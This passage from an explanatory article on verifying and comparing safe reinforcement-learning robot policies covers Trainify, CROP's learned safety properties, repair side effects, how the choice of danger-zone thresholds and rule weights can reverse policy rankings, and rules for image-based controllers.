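On six classic control tasks, all 16 combinations of task, network and rules passed verification, and none broke a rule in simulation. With ordinary training, a separate tool verified 8 of the 16, was inconclusive on two and couldn't handle the other six. Simulation found violations in three of the eight unverified policies, but the other five weren't shown to be unsafe. Jin and colleagues report verdicts and counts of simulated violations, but not violation rates. The "V.R." column in their table stands for "verification result".

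Unlike a violation rate, which covers only single decisions, Trainify's proofs also cover whether the policy enters a violating region and whether harm results. But they require a formula for the environment and few enough inputs that the input space can be divided into boxes. Verifying the CartPole policy, which has four inputs, took nearly an hour per round.

### When a repair causes a new violation

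A network's weights affect its decisions everywhere, so a change that removes violations in one region can create them in another. This also happens in training without any repair. In Jumping World, the worst cell moved across the map within 60 updates. Jin and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that rounds of training and verification improve reliability by themselves, and they check every rule again after each round. Yang and colleagues examined how repairing one rule affects the others. Their algorithm also tests all the rules together, so a repair that breaks another rule leads to another round, and the damage can't remain in the finished network.

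Boetius and Leue describe how a repair that uses their safety critic could undo itself. The first round changes the policy and removes its old counterexamples. In the second, the critic trains only on states that are unsafe for the new policy, so it may "forget" the old ones. The policy can then satisfy the critic by returning to its original weights, and the cycle starts again. Keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this loop.

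Keeping old counterexamples doesn't guarantee that repair will finish in general. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* proves that the guarantee holds for some problems simpler than neural network repair but not for a more general class. The paper doesn't settle whether it holds for rules over a bounded box, which include the behavioral properties that most violation rates are based on.

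The ε-retrain results include one case where retraining may have made a policy less safe. TRPO with ε-retrain had slightly lower violation rates than TRPO without it in the first two areas, but a higher rate in the third (1% against 0.8%). The differences are too small, and the areas too few, to tell a real trade-off from chance.

A guard can't damage the network, but its overrides may take the robot to states that were rare in training, where the policy could break a rule that the guard doesn't enforce.

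A developer can check whether a repair caused new violations by testing the network on the same random inputs from the precondition before and after it. Suppose the network breaks a rule on 400 of 10,000 inputs before the repair, and the repair fixes 200 of these but causes violations on 150 others. The violation rate falls from 4% to 3.5%, but 1.5% of the inputs are newly unsafe, and a guard that uses the old list of violating regions would miss them.

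## Who chooses the properties, and how much does the choice change the result?

The developer usually chooses the properties, and that choice can reverse a ranking of policies. A violation rate is the fraction of the inputs covered by a property's precondition on which the network violates the property, so moving the precondition's boundary can change the rate for the same network. The rate also depends on which properties the developer includes, how much weight each one gets, and whether the policy was trained on them. Some methods learn properties from the robot's own failures, but those properties are also incomplete.

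### Moving the edge of the danger zone

In the example from the first section, policy A has a violation rate of 12.5% and policy B has 2%. Suppose another developer decides that the danger zone is only half as deep, and limits d, the distance to the obstacle, to [0, 0.5]. Policy A goes forward only when d + g exceeds 1.5, which can't happen in the smaller box because g is at most 1. A's rate therefore drops to zero, and a verifier would return "holds". B's rate doubles to 4%, because all of its violations have d below 0.2 and remain in the box while the box's area halves.

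| Outer edge of the danger zone | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 12.5% | 2% |
| d = 0.8 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| d = 0.7 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| d = 0.5 | 0% | 4% |
| d = 0.2 | 0% | 10% |

The two policies tie when the edge is at 0.7. With a wider zone, B ranks first, and with a narrower one, A does.

For the TurtleBot3, Marchesini and colleagues set the edge of the zone by measuring the distance the robot needs to turn away at top speed. But a more cautious developer could add a margin, and a faster robot would need a larger zone. Many thresholds are not based on such a measurement.

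A developer can use a single set of samples to test how much a ranking depends on the edge. They draw the inputs from the widest plausible box, run the networks once, and then recompute each rate using only the samples inside each narrower box. If one policy has the lower rate at every plausible edge, the choice of edge doesn't change the ranking. If the order changes, as it does for A and B, the developer needs to know how dangerous the violations are at each distance.

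The type of precondition also affects the result. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues describe the typical precondition as a small neighborhood around one state, which represents sensor noise or errors in estimating the state. A violation rate over this neighborhood measures how stable one decision is, while a rate over a broad rule, such as "never go forward when an obstacle is close", averages over many different situations. Papers may call both a violation rate, but a low value for one doesn't imply a low value for the other.

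### Rules of unequal severity

When there are several rules, someone also has to decide how much each one counts. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, the surgical study introduced earlier, reports the violation rate for every rule. Its simulated instrument moves to a tumour (approach) and then lifts the fat tissue that covers it (retraction). Eleven rules limit the instrument's position along the x, y and z axes across the two phases. One PPO policy was trained with a penalty of 1 whenever the instrument left its safe workspace or the arm touched an organ, and another was trained without the penalty.

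The two policies' mean violation rates were 3.07% and 27%. They exposed the tumour almost equally well, so the penalty didn't make the robot worse at its task. But the 3.07% is the mean of nine rates of zero, one of 9.4% and one of 24.4%, which is for the limit on the side where the spine lies.

Pore and colleagues suggest weighting the rules using knowledge of the surgical scene, but they don't try it. Their figures show that weights could change the ranking. Another of their policies, trained on only three of the rules, never broke the spine rule but had a mean violation rate of 14.5%. The policy trained on all the rules is clearly better with equal weights, but the policy trained on three rules ranks higher if the spine rule counts more than about six times as much as each of the others.

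Weights apply to whole rules, but mistakes within a rule can also differ in severity. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) lets the developer group outputs into levels. Suppose a robot's network reads a road sign, and the verifier finds that the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so the verifier can't yet determine which sign the network will choose. But if the developer has put both signs in a safety-critical group, and no sign outside the group can get the highest score, the verifier can still conclude that the network won't mistake the sign for an ordinary one, such as a speed limit.

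Marzari and colleagues used these levels to rank adversarial inputs, not policies. A developer could also compute a separate violation rate for each level, for example one for moving slowly towards an obstacle and one for driving at it at full speed. Marzari and colleagues write that the property and its levels depend on the analyst's perspective and judgment, and that the verification literature generally accepts this dependence.

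### Training on the rules that later serve as the test

The surgical study also trained three policies with a penalty for only some of the 11 rules. The table compares their mean violation rates on the penalized and unpenalized rules, calculated from the published rate for each rule. The last column gives the mean rate on those unpenalized rules for the policy trained without any penalty.

| Rules penalized in training | Rate on those rules | Rate on the other rules | No-penalty policy on the other rules |
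|---|---|---|---|
| Three: x and y limits in approach | 0% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Three: z limits in approach, upper x limit in retraction | 4.8% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| Five: the remaining limits in retraction | 0.3% | 27.7% | 35.2% |

Pore and colleagues write that these policies never violated the rules they were trained on, but their table shows two exceptions, with violation rates of 14.3% and 1.6% on one rule each. Still, the penalty nearly eliminated violations of the penalized rules, on which the no-penalty policy averaged between 17% and 37%. The three policies violated the other rules about as often as the policy with no safety training.

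Training a policy to follow one rule can also make it violate another more often. The policy penalized for passing the upper x limit in retraction broke the lower x limit on 100% of that rule's precondition, compared with 11.3% for the no-penalty policy. Pore and colleagues suggest that the policies may avoid some limits by crossing others, but say that this needs more investigation. They do not report how much these rates vary across training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

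Judging a policy only by the rules it trained on can mislead. The policy trained only on the three x and y limits in approach has a violation rate of 0% on those rules, while the policy trained on all 11 rules averages 8.1% on them. An evaluator who checked only those three rules would choose the first policy, even though its overall violation rate is far higher.

The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. Marchesini and colleagues compared the violation penalty with other methods partly by measuring violation rates on the forward, left and right rules, which only the violation penalty had used during training. A lower rate on those rules shows that the penalty reduced the violations it targeted, but it's weak evidence that the robot is safer overall. The collision counts from a room where no method had trained are better evidence.

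One remedy is to hold back some rules for testing, as machine learning developers do with data. The drawback is that the policy doesn't learn those rules. A developer can mostly avoid this by holding rules back only while comparing training methods, then training the final policy on every known rule. That policy needs a different test, such as counting its collisions in rooms it wasn't trained in.

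### How CROP builds rules from collisions

Hand-written rules require the developer to know the robot and its surroundings well, including its size, speed and the obstacles it may meet. In their 2023 paper, Marzari and colleagues note that earlier studies used only three to five general rules, and that writing rules may be infeasible for robots with complex movements, such as four-legged ones. Their alternative is CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties), the method behind the self-collected properties mentioned in the section on training. It works as follows:

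1. When the robot has an unsafe event, such as a collision, take the state one step earlier and the action that the robot chose there.
2. Build a new property that forbids this action in a small box around the earlier state. If an input had the value x, its interval is [x − ε, x]. For a laser reading, this covers obstacles at the same distance or slightly closer.
3. Look for stored properties that forbid the same action and whose boxes contain the earlier state.
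4. Compare the new box with each of these. Two boxes are different if, for at least one input, either interval lies in a known danger range and the gap between the intervals is larger than a threshold β. Otherwise, they are similar.
5. Merge similar boxes into the smallest box that contains both, and store a different box separately.
6. Compute the violation penalty from the stored properties.
7. Empty the store at the start of the next episode.

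For example, suppose the danger range is [0, 0.09], β is 0.1, and the robot has hit something twice while going forward. Its leftmost laser reading was in [0.95, 1] before one collision and in [0.04, 0.09] before the other. One interval lies in the danger range, and the gap between them is 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86, which is more than β, so CROP keeps both properties. Keeping both makes sense because the robot had room on its left in one case but not in the other. If the leftmost readings had been in [0.75, 0.8] and [0.85, 0.9], neither would have been in the danger range, so CROP couldn't have used this input to keep the boxes separate.

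Merging lets a few collisions stand for many similar situations, but it involves guesswork. The robot in the experiments had 21 laser readings and two inputs for the target. If a merge doubles the width of all 23 intervals, the merged box has about 8.4 million times the volume of each original. Nearly all of that box covers situations where the robot never collided, and the forbidden action may be safe in some of them. Most merges will be less extreme because many of the intervals will overlap.

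Emptying the store keeps the number of properties manageable, but it leaves the developer without a complete list of dangerous situations at the end of training. CROP uses its properties to train the policy, and someone still has to choose the properties for judging it.

### Results on hand-written rules

Marzari and colleagues tested CROP on simulated navigation with fixed and with moving obstacles, using ten training runs per method. CROP used β = 0.1 and 10,000 samples per property. They compared CROP with Lagrangian PPO, a fixed penalty per collision, and a violation penalty that used only hand-written rules.

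With fixed obstacles, CROP reached the most goals and clearly reduced collisions. With moving obstacles, it did as well as or better than the other methods on both measures. Its sampled violation rate at the end of training was also 0.09 to 5.87 points lower than with either of the other two penalties. But the number of samples depended on how many properties each method used, so these rates may have been measured on different sets of properties.

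A formal check of the finished policies avoids this problem by measuring every policy's violation rate on the same five hand-written rules from earlier work. The table gives the sum of the five rates for each kind of training room, next to the unfamiliar-room collision costs from the section on training.

| Method | Sum of rates, fixed obstacles | Sum of rates, moving obstacles | Collision cost, unfamiliar room |
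|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| Penalty from hand-written rules | 1.89 | 1.83 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.22 | 2.03 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |
| Collision penalty | 2.58 | 2.17 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |

CROP had the lowest total in both settings. It hadn't trained on the hand-written rules used for judging, so this is a fairer test than the one by Marchesini and colleagues. CROP beat the collision penalty by about five standard errors in each setting, if the five rates vary independently. Its lead over the penalty from hand-written rules is only about one standard error, so those two are roughly tied.

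The table also shows the clearest case of a metric misleading an evaluator after policies were trained on it. The policies trained on hand-written rules had the second-lowest total violation rate in both settings, but in the unfamiliar room they had about 35 times the collision cost of the policies trained with a collision penalty. Without the rule-trained policies, ranking by violation rate would give the same order as ranking by collisions. The rule-trained policies also reached 8.2 goals on average, close to the 8.4 for the collision-penalty policies, so an evaluator could not have found the problem from either the success measure or the violation rate.

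A likely explanation is that many of the collisions fell outside the preconditions of the hand-written rules, so they brought no penalty. Marchesini and colleagues had already found such gaps in their own hand-written rules. The two papers used different sensors and rules, so this only partly explains the failure.

### Failures not yet met and failures not foreseen

The main objection to CROP is that it can learn only from failures that have already happened. If a robot never meets a glass door in training, CROP will never create a rule about glass doors. Marzari and colleagues reply that the number of properties in use tended to grow towards the end of training, which they take as a sign that the robot was finding borderline cases a developer would have trouble anticipating. This is a good answer for rare situations in the training rooms, but not for situations the simulator leaves out.

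CROP can also forbid the wrong action, since it always forbids the last one before the unsafe event. If a moving obstacle hits a robot that is standing still, CROP would create a rule against standing still, even if the robot could no longer escape and should have moved several steps earlier.

Hand-written rules have the opposite weakness, because they cover only the failures that someone foresaw. They can still work well when the developer understands the danger. In the aircraft experiment, a network that rarely broke two simple rules did almost as well as one that satisfied 15 expert rules. Marchesini and colleagues concede that such rules are hard to write for robots with unknown dynamics, but argue that developers of safety-critical systems usually know enough to write them.

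Developers can combine the two kinds of rules, as Marchesini and colleagues did in their experiments by adding a generated property to the hand-written ones. They can also measure what the rules miss by logging every collision in the test runs and counting how many began in situations that no precondition covers. If half of them did, a low violation rate on those rules is weak evidence that the robot is safe.

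More recent work learns the boundary of the safe region instead of a list of boxes. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network h on states that safety sensors have marked as safe or unsafe. Training pushes h above a small positive number on the safe states and below a small negative number on the unsafe ones, and the learned safe set is where h is at least zero. The method also learns a group of models that predict how the system moves. The paper bounds the probability that the system leaves the safe set within a given time.

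These limits apply to the real system only if it starts in the learned safe set and that set lies entirely inside the truly safe region. Evaluating h once at the start of an episode checks the first condition but not the second. The learned set may contain a dangerous region that the training data missed, so the objection to CROP applies here too. A learned model of the dynamics could help by predicting accidents that haven't happened yet, if it is accurate where there is little data. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists the mismatch between models and real environments as an open problem for verification.

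### Rules about images

Writing a precondition is much harder when the policy sees images. For a laser sensor, "an obstacle is close ahead" can be written as an interval for one number. For a camera, the same situation can look like many different images, and a box that lets every pixel vary independently would contain mostly noise.

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), there is usually no precise mathematical description of which inputs can really occur, so the usual workaround is to use small regions around the training images as preconditions. A violation rate over these regions would measure how the network handles slight changes to those images, but not whether it recognizes an obstacle in a new one.

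Another approach is to shrink the image until simple rules apply. Marzari describes this for the colonoscopy robot from the section on choosing policies. The method divides each camera image into a 4 × 4 grid and gives the network the average brightness of each square. Bright squares suggest that the colon wall is close, because it reflects the camera's light. There are four rules, one for each edge of the image. Each rule forbids steering towards its edge when the squares along that edge have a brightness of 0.8 to 1 and the others have 0 to 0.6.

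The developer chose these thresholds, and they leave gaps. An image with a single square at 0.7 lies outside all four preconditions, even if the rest of the image shows a wall directly above the camera. The three policies that passed all four rules therefore did so only for images with a sharp contrast between bright and dark squares. All 300 policies trained with plain PPO broke the rule for the upper edge, and Marzari suggests that such images may have been rare in their training. The grid also discards most of the picture, which is acceptable only if the task doesn't depend on small details.

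*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes rules for camera-based controllers over a short list of numbers, z, that represents the image, instead of over pixels. For example, one region of z represents images of a right turn, and the rule requires the steering output to stay in the range for right turns throughout that region. One could compute a violation rate over the region by sampling z, as one does with laser readings. The result would depend on how well z represents real images and on who decided which values of z count as a right turn.

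Marchesini and colleagues say that extending their method to images is possible in principle but needs more research. They suggest that reinforcement learning methods that learn a model of the environment could use it to work out the unsafe area. That would replace the hand-drawn box with a predicted one, and errors in the model would affect the violation rate.
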